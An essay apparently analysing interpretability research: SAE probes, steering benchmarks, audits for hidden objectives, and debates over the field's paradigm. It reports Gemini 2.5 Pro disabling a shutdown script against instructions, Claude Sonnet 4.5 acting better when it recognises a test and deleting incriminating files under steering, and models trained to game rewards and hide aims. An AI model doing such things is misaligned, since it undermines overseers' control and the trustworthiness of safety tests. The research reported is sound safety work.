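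Lindsey and colleagues had similar doubts about rhymes. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", models seemed to combine several rough rules about how a word should end. The researchers could not tell whether the models work this way or the transcoders had split one feature into pieces. In many other cases, there were too many error nodes for anyone to follow the circuit.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method more strictly, on a circuit that researchers had already worked out by other means. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced this behaviour to neurons that favour years later than the first one. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents and wrote its own program for the graphs.

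The broad result held up, because several influential latents favoured larger numbers. But the most influential latent for one of the answers depended little on the starting year, and could favour 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11. A third, ranked 14th of 137 in influence, favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire had picked its latents from a single prompt, whereas Hanna, Liu and Variengien had pooled many prompts, so some of the odd latents might disappear in a larger sample.

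*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of Anthropic's case studies using the model's neurons instead of a transcoder, and got analogous results. The original finding is therefore less likely to be an artifact of the transcoders, because the neurons are part of the model itself.

The collaborators hadn't settled how to judge a transcoder either. Fine-tuning one set on GPT-2 to keep the model's predictions closer to the original reduced the gap between the predictions from 0.33 to 0.20. But it also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. This score measures how much of the answer the graph traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. The collaborators went by the replacement score and dropped the fine-tuning, but noted that a different balance in the training might have worked.

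The five organisations' results are not five independent tests, because they used one method, wrote up the results together and ran some of the graphs on transcoders from Google DeepMind's public suite. Goodfire came closest to an independent check, since it trained its own transcoder and compared the results with an explanation that predates the method. The joint write-up is better evidence of a shared procedure than of independent confirmation, because researchers from rival companies put their names to the same list of the method's flaws.

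## Trials of the tools on practical safety problems

The researchers who compared attribution graphs judged their transcoders by the replacement score, a measure that interpretability researchers invented for those graphs. If a tool does well only on measures of this kind, the evidence for it may be circular. Practical trials use standards from outside interpretability, such as whether a request is harmful or whether a model has a hidden aim, which don't depend on what anyone thinks a feature is. A trial can also show whether researchers can use a feature to find out something else. Hacking became convinced that electrons are real because physicists could use them in this way.

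Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reasoned in much the same way in March 2025. Nobody can check a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against a model's true features, so they looked for a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability and compared SAEs with the usual method for that task.

### Detecting harmful requests

The task was to detect harmful requests to the model Gemma 2 9B. The usual method is a linear probe trained on all the numbers in an activation. An SAE probe is trained the same way, but on only a few SAE latents. Smith and colleagues expected this restriction to help with unfamiliar requests, because a probe trained on the full activation might pick up patterns specific to the training data, while a few latents for danger or violence should still apply.

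The probes' training set contained 4,046 prompts. Some harmful ones included jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Some harmless ones looked harmful, for example because they asked the model to count the words in a dangerous request. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets and were disguised in different ways.

The score was the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and more than 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could reliably separate harmful from harmless prompts, even in the training set. With about 20 latents, the SAE probe did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further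 on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Part of the reason was that the SAEs had discarded useful information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations reconstructed by Gemma Scope's SAEs, performance fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A small reconstruction error can therefore matter most in the situations a safety monitor is meant to handle.

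The latents also helped reveal unintended differences between the datasets. One of the latents that best separated the two kinds of prompt responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed such differences before the main test, which probably helped the linear probe too.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested the same idea on 113 datasets using Gemma Scope, and used Llama Scope to check a second model. They made the task harder in four ways: providing few examples, making one answer rare, mislabeling some examples, and changing the kind of text between training and testing.

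Trying many SAE probes and reporting only the best would have favoured SAEs by luck, so in most comparisons Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each dataset on one set of examples and scored it on another. They did this once with only ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score was slightly lower than with ordinary methods alone. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement when examples were few or one answer was rare. In direct comparisons, SAE probes also did worse than ordinary methods when labels were wrong or the text was changed.

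In one failure, a latent for "living room" scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. It hardly responded to the French phrase. A user who saw a label such as "mentions of living rooms" would have expected it to respond in both languages.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues had been using only the last token. When they adopted the Anthropic method, SAE probes went from winning on 2.2% of datasets to winning on 19.6%, but the ordinary methods in the comparison still used only the last token. Once those methods included a probe that learned which tokens to attend to, the figure fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues write that they were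 "initially tricked by promising results" several times in this way.

These two are less independent than they look, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies and both studies used Gemma Scope. Their agreement is still informative, since the 113 datasets cover much more than harmful requests.

### Steering compared with asking

A researcher who wants a model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge can add a direction to its activations or ask it to in the prompt. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods and several others on two Gemma 2 models. The 500 concepts it used came from the public labels of Gemma Scope's SAE latents, so each concept had a latent that at least nominally matched it.

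A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{i}+\frac{1}{f}}$$

which punishes a bad result on any one of them. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, while 2, 2 and 0 count as 0. An answer that mentions the bridge in every sentence and ignores the question therefore scores nothing.

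| Method | Detecting the concept (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing latents with labelled examples instead of by their published labels raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Bad labels therefore explain much of the SAEs' poor detection results. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

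The linear probe and the difference between averages also detect concepts about equally well, but one steers more than twice as well as the other. As with SAE latents, these simpler directions can detect a concept well without being as good at producing it.

Later work has made SAEs look better at steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov reported in 2025 that steering improved two- or threefold when they discarded latents that respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on the output. If the average in the table improved by that much, it would rise to between 0.33 and 0.50, which is close to ReFT-r1 but still far below prompting. The gap between SAEs and other steering directions may therefore be largely due to the choice of latent.

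### Were these fair tests?

Marks, who works on auditing models at Anthropic, replied to Smith and colleagues that their experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. He thought there had never been a strong reason to expect better generalisation, and argued that even a perfect SAE might give no advantage in sorting prompts.

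Smith and colleagues had similar doubts. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even an ideal dictionary would capture it poorly, or the SAEs may lack the right directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives some support to the second explanation. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features.

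Another reader, in the same discussion as Marks, pointed out that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the prompts. A linear probe learns the labellers' concept because it is trained on their labels, so an SAE that correctly finds the model's concept might score worse. The reader suggested predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, instead of how people classified the request. This would be a better test of whether a latent represents a concept the model uses.

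Marks has in mind a different use, for cases where nobody can collect examples that separate a good reason for an answer from a bad one. He and others used SAE latents to remove a classifier's reliance on gender when it sorted biographies by occupation, without any labelled examples that isolated gender. A simpler method, deleting gendered words from the text, later also did well, although it had seemed that other methods could hardly do this task. Marks accepts that this result made the demonstration less impressive, but thinks harder cases of the same kind may still need interpretability.

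These replies are good reasons not to conclude that latents are unreal, but they are a weaker defence of SAEs as monitoring tools. Someone who has to detect harmful requests now should use the linear probe, whatever explains its success. Google DeepMind's team drew a similar lesson when it reduced its work on SAEs.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Auditing is closer to the use that Marks recommends, because an auditor has to discover what is wrong with a model without knowing in advance what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers and to conceal this aim. They then asked four teams to investigate the model, and three found the hidden objective.

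SAEs at first looked like one of the best methods for the audit. But Marks later wrote that semantic search, which looks up texts by meaning and needs no access to activations, was a good alternative for examining the training data. The audit therefore shows that people can find a planted objective, but it is weak evidence that they needed latents to do it. Bricken and colleagues later repeated the exercise with AI agents as the auditors. This made it repeatable, but the repeat was not independent, because they also worked at Anthropic and used the same model.

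Testing on one model can't show which tools work in general, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to avoid confessing it. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

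With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings of raw text and the target continued them outside its usual role as an assistant. Goodfire's released SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target. Averaged across the tools, the agent's success rate was lowest, at 22.2%, on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had received the stronger training against confession. On these models, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve additional tools than with conversation alone.

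SAEs had one clear success, on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent detected the scepticism once in 16 runs without SAEs and eight times with them, because latents about regulation and criticism of governments prompted it to ask about AI policy. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, also missed some good evidence. In a model that cheated on impossible programming problems, the SAE showed latents about competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. A better investigator might have learned more from the same latents. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that fine-tuning tends to leave traces that are easy to find, so their models may be easier to audit than ones whose problems arose on their own. They released the models and the agent, so anyone can rerun the comparison with another investigator.

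### Does Claude behave because it recognises a test?

The most interesting favourable case is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a 2025 report on the model's abilities and safety. During safety tests, Claude often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. If it behaved well only because it suspected this, the tests would be poor evidence of its behaviour in ordinary use.

Anthropic's researchers collected fourteen directions that might be related to recognising a test. Ten were SAE latents, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", "Fantasy / fiction" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another, for example "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". The researchers then inhibited each direction by steering the model away from it at every token. This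 shifts the activation by a fixed amount, so it does not exactly remove the activation's component along the direction.

The main test had 100 scenarios that gave Claude a chance to misbehave, apparently unobserved. Normally it mentioned the test in more than 80% of them and misbehaved in none. Inhibiting any of the fourteen directions reduced the mentions. Misbehaviour stayed at zero for some directions, rose to between 1 and 5% for several others, and reached 8 or 9% at most. In one scenario, Claude ordinarily refused to delete files that would incriminate it, but it deleted them when the researchers inhibited the direction for the contrast between being tested and having a conversation.

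As a control, they inhibited ten random latents at the same strength as the chosen ones, and Claude never misbehaved. That makes it less likely that any strong disturbance would have had this effect. The control is weaker for the four contrasts, because their strengths were not standardised in the same way. The card's text doesn't identify which direction produced the highest rate, so one can't credit the 8 or 9% specifically to an SAE or to a simple contrast. In longer conversations, the latent for fake or suspicious content and the contrast between fiction and reality each increased several kinds of worrying behaviour.

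The researchers also tuned the strengths to produce large effects without making the text incoherent. They concede that the disturbance may have damaged Claude's reasoning somewhat, or that a direction may combine recognition of tests with ethical behaviour. They therefore looked for a connection without intervening, in 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Four of the latents predicted misbehaviour weakly but better than chance, even when Claude had not mentioned a test.

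The result also varied by test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent, and in a test about financial crimes it stayed at zero. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the main scenarios without interference. Anthropic concludes that the newer model behaves well partly because it recognises tests, and that it had also improved in other ways, which seems fair.

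Here researchers used internal directions to investigate something else, whether a safety test could be trusted. They came closer to Hacking's stronger condition than anyone who merely makes a model talk about a bridge. But they lacked anything as exact as a physicist's knowledge of the charge on an electron. They knew how far they had moved the activations, but not how much of the model's recognition of a test they had removed or what else they had changed.

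Outsiders can investigate this worry, but they can't inhibit the same directions in Claude because its weights are private. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, couldn't rule out that the model's recognition of tests partly explained its low rates of deception. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua describes a similar project at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, on models trained to act differently when someone is evaluating them. Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda report in the resulting paper that steering made such a model act as if it were in ordinary use. This supports the method on a model whose behaviour the researchers had planted themselves, but it doesn't check the numbers for Claude. Marks's involvement also means that the project was not wholly outside Anthropic.

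Anthropic has also run this kind of experiment on another of its models. More recently, it wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, but that this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

### Using latents to train a model

Alibaba's Qwen Team uses SAEs for more ordinary faults. In one example from *Qwen-Scope*, a model answering an English question switched to Chinese partway through. The team ranked the latents by activity, found a Chinese-language latent near the top, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English. Turning up another latent made the model continue a modern Chinese story in a classical style.

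These are single examples, and the difference between average activations on English and Chinese text might have worked as well. The team's training methods are more distinctive. To discourage the model from switching between languages, the team adds a penalty to the training loss when latents for particular languages are active. Training can then change the model's weights so that nobody has to intervene while the model is running.

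Endless repetition is hard to train away because it is rare. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If the model almost never repeats itself endlessly during training, there are few bad answers to discourage. The team therefore steers the model along repetition latents to produce bad answers deliberately, and trains the model against them.

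All these applications use SAE latents for selection and steering, but their success can be judged without referring to the latents, since a reader can see whether an answer changes language or repeats itself. This avoids one kind of circularity, in which a tool is used to confirm its own success. The results don't establish whether the latent is how the model represents Chinese, because penalizing it could work even if it merely tended to be active when the model was about to write in Chinese.

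Outside researchers can download the SAEs and repeat the steering examples. Checking the training methods takes more work, because they have to retrain a model and compare the result with that of a method that doesn't use latents. The Qwen Team made the tool, chose the applications and reported the outcome, so an outside comparison would be stronger evidence than more examples from the team.

### A common object, or an exchange?

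Anthropic's auditors listed SAE latents and simple contrasts together and judged both by their effect on Claude's behaviour. They didn't have to decide whether "Fantasy / fiction" and "Living in a simulation or dream" were two features, two pieces of one feature, or two products of the SAE's training. They found that Claude mentioned tests less and sometimes misbehaved after they pushed against this direction. This is a thin description in Galison's sense, so people who think features are real and people who think latents are convenient clusters can both accept it. Marks himself was happy to treat SAEs as a kind of "fancy clustering", linked only loosely to the model's mechanisms.

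Inhibiting any of the fourteen directions reduced Claude's remarks about being tested, which could suggest that they all relate to its recognition of tests. But the two methods were not independent, because the auditors had chosen some of the latents for pointing in nearly the same direction as the contrasts. Also, only some of the directions affected misbehaviour. Anthropic suspects that several internal representations contribute to recognising a test, and it cannot determine which of them another laboratory would have to find in its own model to have found the same thing.

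It is less clear that this was an exchange between two groups. Marks has worked on both SAEs and audits. Arthur Conmy helped run Google DeepMind's trial and is listed under Anthropic in AuditBench. Galison's trading zones require groups with fairly stable practices and beliefs of their own, and these researchers look more like one community that has left a central term undefined. The Qwen Team's work is a better candidate for trade. Developers who want a model to stay in English can use a latent from interpretability researchers as a training signal without considering whether it is a feature.

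## What researchers say they are studying

Interpretability researchers, unlike the developers who use their latents, often write about what they think they are studying. In 2025 several also debated whether their field had a paradigm. Sharkey (2025) claimed in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that it had always had one.

Researchers' statements about what they are studying are good evidence of their aims and how they define their terms, but weaker evidence of how they work. A researcher may write that features are only a convenient way of speaking and then spend a month looking for the "real" feature behind a latent. Google DeepMind's team released its second suite of SAEs even though it no longer prioritized such tools.

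Most people in these debates build the tools or once promoted them. Sharkey co-wrote one of the papers that brought SAEs into the field and now develops a different method at Goodfire. Toolmakers are more believable when they criticise their own earlier tools than when they praise them, though they may exaggerate the faults if they have a replacement to offer.

### A borrowed paradigm in crisis

Sharkey thinks interpretability took nearly all of its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition that explains thought using networks of simple units. These fields already held that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons and overlap with others, and that abstract representations build on simpler ones.

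The methods also have counterparts in neuroscience. Researchers who collect the texts that most strongly activate a latent are doing roughly what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did in 1959, when they looked for the images that made single neurons in a cat's brain fire. Patching resembles experiments in which neuroscientists cool or burn part of a brain to see what stops working. The findings look alike too. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 interpretability researchers reported one in an artificial network that responded to Donald Trump.

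Sharkey sees smaller paradigms within this one, which he calls waves. The first ran from about 2012 to 2021. Many people at the time doubted that deep networks contained any orderly structure, so simply finding some was a contribution. The wave ran into a crisis over neurons that responded to several unrelated things. Neuroscientists had known of such neurons, perhaps since 1998, and called the phenomenon "mixed selectivity". Sharkey thinks the crisis arose because interpretability had failed to borrow the idea.

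The second wave began in 2022 with Anthropic's work on superposition, and SAEs soon followed. For a while the research looked like Kuhn's normal science. For example, early SAEs gave active latents values that were too low, and several groups treated this as a puzzle and designed SAEs that avoided the problem.

Other problems on Sharkey's list have been harder to solve, including splitting and absorption, the difficulty of saying where a multidimensional feature ends, and the lack of any explanation for how features are arranged. Researchers also have several ways to handle a representation that spans many layers, but these don't fit together. He thinks the most serious problem is that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, and he suspects that many of the others follow from it. By June 2025 he considered the second wave to be in crisis, and he thought the final trigger was Google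 DeepMind's disappointing trial of SAEs on harmful requests. He acknowledged that some good researchers didn't feel this crisis and were still making progress.

Sharkey calls all of these anomalies, but not all of them are anomalies in Kuhn's sense. Kuhn used the word for a result that goes against what the paradigm led people to expect. The trial on harmful requests fits, since the team had predicted the opposite outcome, but a missing definition is not a result. A field can do without a definition for a long time, as nineteenth-century chemists did with the atom. Without one, though, researchers have no agreed test for whether two of them have found the same feature, so even Sharkey, who says that the field has a paradigm, does not think it has a settled research object.

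He also concedes that the answer depends on whether interpretability is treated as a branch of neuroscience, from which it inherits a paradigm, or as a branch of machine learning. In the second case, he writes, it "could very validly be said to be pre-paradigmatic", because its researchers are still fighting for recognition within machine learning and have yet to establish agreed facts, concepts and practices. He regards both views as reasonable and says he prefers the first because of his own route into the field.

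One reader of *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, who has a background in neuroscience, was less sure about the family resemblance. Turning part of a system up or down is the most basic experiment in almost every science, so interpretability researchers would surely have thought of it without neuroscience. The ideas Sharkey lists also date from a time when neuroscience, psychology and AI were less separate than they are now. This reader found other parallels more convincing, such as looking for rings and cycles with dimensionality reduction, which compresses activations into a few numbers.

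### Mechanisms instead of features

Sharkey hopes that a third wave might grow out of parameter decomposition, which he and others have been developing. An SAE divides up a model's activations. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights, by writing the full list of them, $\theta$, as a sum:

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_n$$

Infinitely many sets of components add up to $\theta$, so the method adds two conditions. The model should need as few components as possible for any given input, and each component should be as simple as possible. For instance, if one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, deleting it should not change the model's answer to a question about tax. Sharkey calls components that meet these conditions the network's mechanisms.

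A tiny layer that doubles each of two numbers shows how the conditions work. Here are two ways of splitting its weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the input is always $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. The split into 2s and 0s is better here, because the layer needs only one component for each input and the other contributes nothing, whereas with the split into 1s and −1s it always needs both. If the inputs were $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ instead, the split into 1s and −1s would be better.

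So we can use the method to choose between descriptions that fit the weights equally well, which successful steering did not let us do for the activation $(2,0)$. But the result depends on the inputs, and on the assumption that a network's real parts are the ones that let us describe it most briefly. Someone who doubts that the sparsest description of an activation is the true one can have much the same doubt about the weights.

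In this scheme a feature is whatever property of the input activates a particular mechanism. Features are therefore no longer basic units, because they are defined by the network's computation. Sharkey thinks this would resolve several of the anomalies. A feature with two dimensions, for example, would come from a mechanism that works on two dimensions at once. Splitting should also have a limit, because components that must add up to the original weights can only be so simple and so rarely active, whereas one can always add more latents to an SAE.

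He also argues that no mechanism can go missing, since the components always account for all the weights. One commenter pointed out that researchers might explain many small components and still be left with a large one that nobody understands, which would be hard to tell apart from having missed something. Another worried that different mechanisms might need the same weights at full strength, in which case the method could end up with the whole model as a single component.

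Sharkey himself said the methods available in 2025 were not yet scalable or robust enough to show that any of this works in practice. He also said a third wave would need a new consensus, which a good theory doesn't guarantee.

Adam Shai tested Sharkey's argument by rewriting it. He copied the paragraphs in which Sharkey explains what is new about parameter decomposition, replaced "Parameter" with "Activation", and defined mechanisms as circuits of decomposed activations. The paragraphs still made sense, but "Activation Decomposition" is more or less what second-wave researchers already do, and Shai did not believe it was a new paradigm. He attributed part of the problem to loose language. People who write that features are the fundamental units of a network may mean representations or SAE latents, and they usually assume that these must affect the computation.

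Sharkey answered that he had never called his method a new paradigm. He had designed it to solve the second wave's problems, so it was bound to resemble that wave. But he expected it to make people less confused about features and circuits.

It might do so for those who adopt his definitions. But "mechanism" is no more settled than "feature". Barez and colleagues use it for the organisation of activations, the units in them, or the operations on them that together produce a behaviour. A group of attention heads would qualify even if it matched none of Sharkey's components. So two researchers could agree that mechanisms are basic and still be looking for different things.

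The commenter TsviBT asked what word Sharkey would leave for a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. Someone suggested just saying that interpretability lacks good paradigms. The argument for having a single word was that fields in this condition may have a lot in common, including how people should do research in them. Shai guessed that most people who call the field preparadigmatic mean only that it has no useful paradigm yet, and asked whether the distinction should change what an ordinary researcher does. Sharkey doubted it. The dispute is thus partly about wording, since neither side thinks the inherited concepts are good enough.

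### Two communities and one adjective

Researchers don't agree on what makes interpretability "mechanistic" either. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four uses of the word. The narrow technical sense covers research that finds the causal mechanisms connecting a network's input to its output through its internal representations. The broader technical sense covers any study of activations or weights. People also use the word for whatever a particular community produces, and some now apply it to nearly all interpretability research.

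A few researchers want a stricter definition than any of these, under which an explanation must cover the whole causal path from input to output. Even an account of induction heads would not be enough. These heads help a model continue "ABABA" with "B", but a full explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it turns the heads' output into a prediction.

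The confusion arose when the term "mechanistic interpretability" moved from computer vision to language models. Chris Olah coined it to distinguish his work on image models from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer. He first used it publicly in 2020. The distinction was real in computer vision, but in 2021 his group turned to language models, where researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying neurons, attention and internal representations for years. The NLP researchers had held their own workshop since 2018.

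Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, because they feared that language models might threaten humanity's survival. Until the middle of 2023 they mostly shared their results on internet forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. They could easily think that NLP researchers weren't interested, while many NLP researchers didn't know the newcomers existed. When they began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing old tools.

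The newcomers could also have learned from NLP researchers' earlier mistakes. The two communities used similar methods well before they shared the same habits of checking them. In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Heap and colleagues published a comparable test of SAEs, using scrambled models, in 2025, about two years after SAEs became popular.

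Saphra and Wiegreffe also show how the label "mechanistic interpretability" could depend on who did the work instead of which method they used. In a 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda gave activation patching that label and credited Meng and colleagues with the technique, but he did not give their paper the same label.

Many NLP researchers have since adopted the label "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe mention grants, keen students and free pizza among the attractions. Counting papers labelled mechanistic would therefore partly measure the word's appeal, much as counting oncogene researchers in 1984 partly measured the pull of the bandwagon. NLP researchers are still more likely to borrow from linguistics and automata theory, while the other group focuses more on circuits.

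Saphra and Wiegreffe list their own earlier papers with the older community's work, so they have some interest in showing that others overlooked it. But the dates of those papers are easy to check, and Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with making the field popular. They believe that the two communities have the same goals and should work together. Similar methods alone would be poor evidence of shared goals. Both groups studied transformers, whose activations anyone with the weights can record and overwrite, so they would probably have ended up with similar methods even if their goals differed.

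### Google DeepMind keeps the tools and changes the goal

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. It would instead choose problems relevant to the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress with "proxy tasks", objective tests on today's models that stand in for those problems. Barez and colleagues call this approach pragmatic interpretability. Its supporters are willing to use any method that works, including methods that don't involve looking inside the model.

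One of the team's own investigations illustrates this. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown did, it always complied. They stopped there, without patching anything or training an SAE. A researcher who wanted a full causal account would have had more work to do, since nobody had found out how the network weighs one instruction against another.

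The team's experience with SAEs was one reason for the change. The team had spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, but could not say how accurate they needed to be or what a better score was good for. It learned more once it tried SAEs on practical tasks. The team still recommends them for discovering things nobody thought to look for. For researchers who already know which concept they want to study, it recommends collecting examples of the concept and using a simpler method, such as a probe.

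The team's standards changed along with its goal. It now wants a special justification for studying toy models or very small ones such as GPT-2 small, the usual subject of research on circuits, because the results may be quirks that don't carry over to the systems people worry about. The team says its new programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability and that the name doesn't matter. It still uses probes and steering, so you couldn't tell from a list of its tools that it had given up its old goal.

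Some readers thought it had given up too much. One argued that researchers who choose projects by their expected impact will miss the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Others replied that most progress comes in modest steps, and that people can reduce the risks of AI considerably without a deep theory of intelligence. The team was divided over how much research should follow curiosity alone, and it did not ask anyone to stop attempting full reverse-engineering. A long-standing sceptic complained that the outcome had been foreseeable, and blamed the community for following admired individuals.

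A more favourable comment quoted Kuhn, who wrote that paradigms gain their status by outperforming their competitors on a few problems that practitioners regard as acute. On this view, a field shows that it has become paradigmatic by succeeding on proxy tasks.

The quotation supports the team less than it seems to. Kuhn describes a group whose members agree on which problems are acute, whereas the team tells researchers to choose tasks partly by comparative advantage, which may lead different laboratories to different tasks. Kuhn also requires the solution to come from the paradigm. Reading the model's reasoning and rewording a prompt solved the Gemini problem but did not support any theory of features.

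Other researchers defend the original goal, which Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability. They draw mainly on a 2025 statement by Leo Gao, who had worked on SAEs at OpenAI. Gao argues that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures or deception in more capable systems, so researchers should aim for a theory that predicts what a model's internal algorithms will do. He accepts that current tools fall far short of this and proposes starting with loose measures of success, then tightening them as methods improve. One measure is whether the description of a feature lets someone predict when it will be active, and another is whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

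Gao and the Google DeepMind team both want measurable progress, but they would judge the same experiment differently. When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests, the pragmatists saw a success because the safety tests became more informative. The work was unfinished by Gao's measures because no one had explained how Claude recognises a test. Gao and Nanda had both worked on SAEs, so unfamiliarity with the tool is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

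### Six programmes with overlapping methods

Barez and colleagues divide current research into six "orientations", which they define as research programmes with their own goals, assumptions and trade-offs. They define a method as an established procedure that several orientations may use. Their survey therefore separates researchers' goals from the tools they use.

| Orientation | Aim | Main assumption | What counts as success |
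|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Help make present and future models safe | Useful work doesn't require full understanding | Good results on proxy tasks |
| Ambitious | Explain a model's computation completely | Partial understanding can't guarantee safety | Faithful explanations that allow prediction |
| Developmental | Explain how a model's internal structure forms | Training leaves measurable signs of each stage | Signs that match the formation of a mechanism |
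| Across time | Predict and shape what a model will learn | Early training holds clues to later behaviour | Accurate forecasts and effective changes to training |
| Introspective | Get models to explain themselves | Models can report things that outsiders can't easily recover | Self-reports that match the model's internals |
| Automated | Analyse large models with little human labour | Manual analysis is the bottleneck | Broad coverage with faithful explanations |

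The methods overlap a good deal. Pragmatic researchers use probes to monitor models, and those who study training run probes on successive checkpoints. Researchers who want a complete explanation and those who want an automatic one both use circuit discovery. Even researchers who study introspection by asking a model questions need the older tools to check its answers. For example, if a model says that it used a certain fact, patching in a different fact should change its conclusion.

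Suppose two groups run the same probe on every checkpoint of a Pythia model and find that the probe's accuracy jumps halfway through training. A developmental group would ask what changed in the network, and might check whether the jump coincides with a change in the local learning coefficient, a measure of the model's effective complexity. A group working across time would ask whether the jump could have been predicted from earlier checkpoints, and whether different training data would have prevented it. Both groups would accept the graph, but each could think the other had left out the important part.

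These programmes differ somewhat from the competing schools that Kuhn found in young sciences. Barez and colleagues say that researchers can combine the programmes, for example to seek a full theory of how a circuit forms during training. Still, they conclude that the field has "crystallised into divergent research orientations" and has not converged on one approach.

Their survey is also an account by people who do the research it describes. Stella Biderman, one of its senior advisers, helped to propose the orientation that studies models across time, and the survey cites Barez's own work for the automated one. Saphra is also a co-author, and the survey's criticism of inconsistent terms cites her paper with Wiegreffe, so it doesn't independently confirm the criticism in that paper. These researchers are well placed to say what they want from their own programmes, but their list doesn't show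 how many researchers follow each one, or how closely.

Barez and colleagues deliberately take no position on what mathematical form features have, and they treat existing methods for finding features as working approximations. They mention a view, similar to Sharkey's, that features may be by-products of the way circuits work rather than separate objects. They also ask whether researchers should expect a single correct description of a mechanism or accept several. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are committed to a single description, but a pragmatic researcher who only needs a steering direction to work can use the same library without answering the question.
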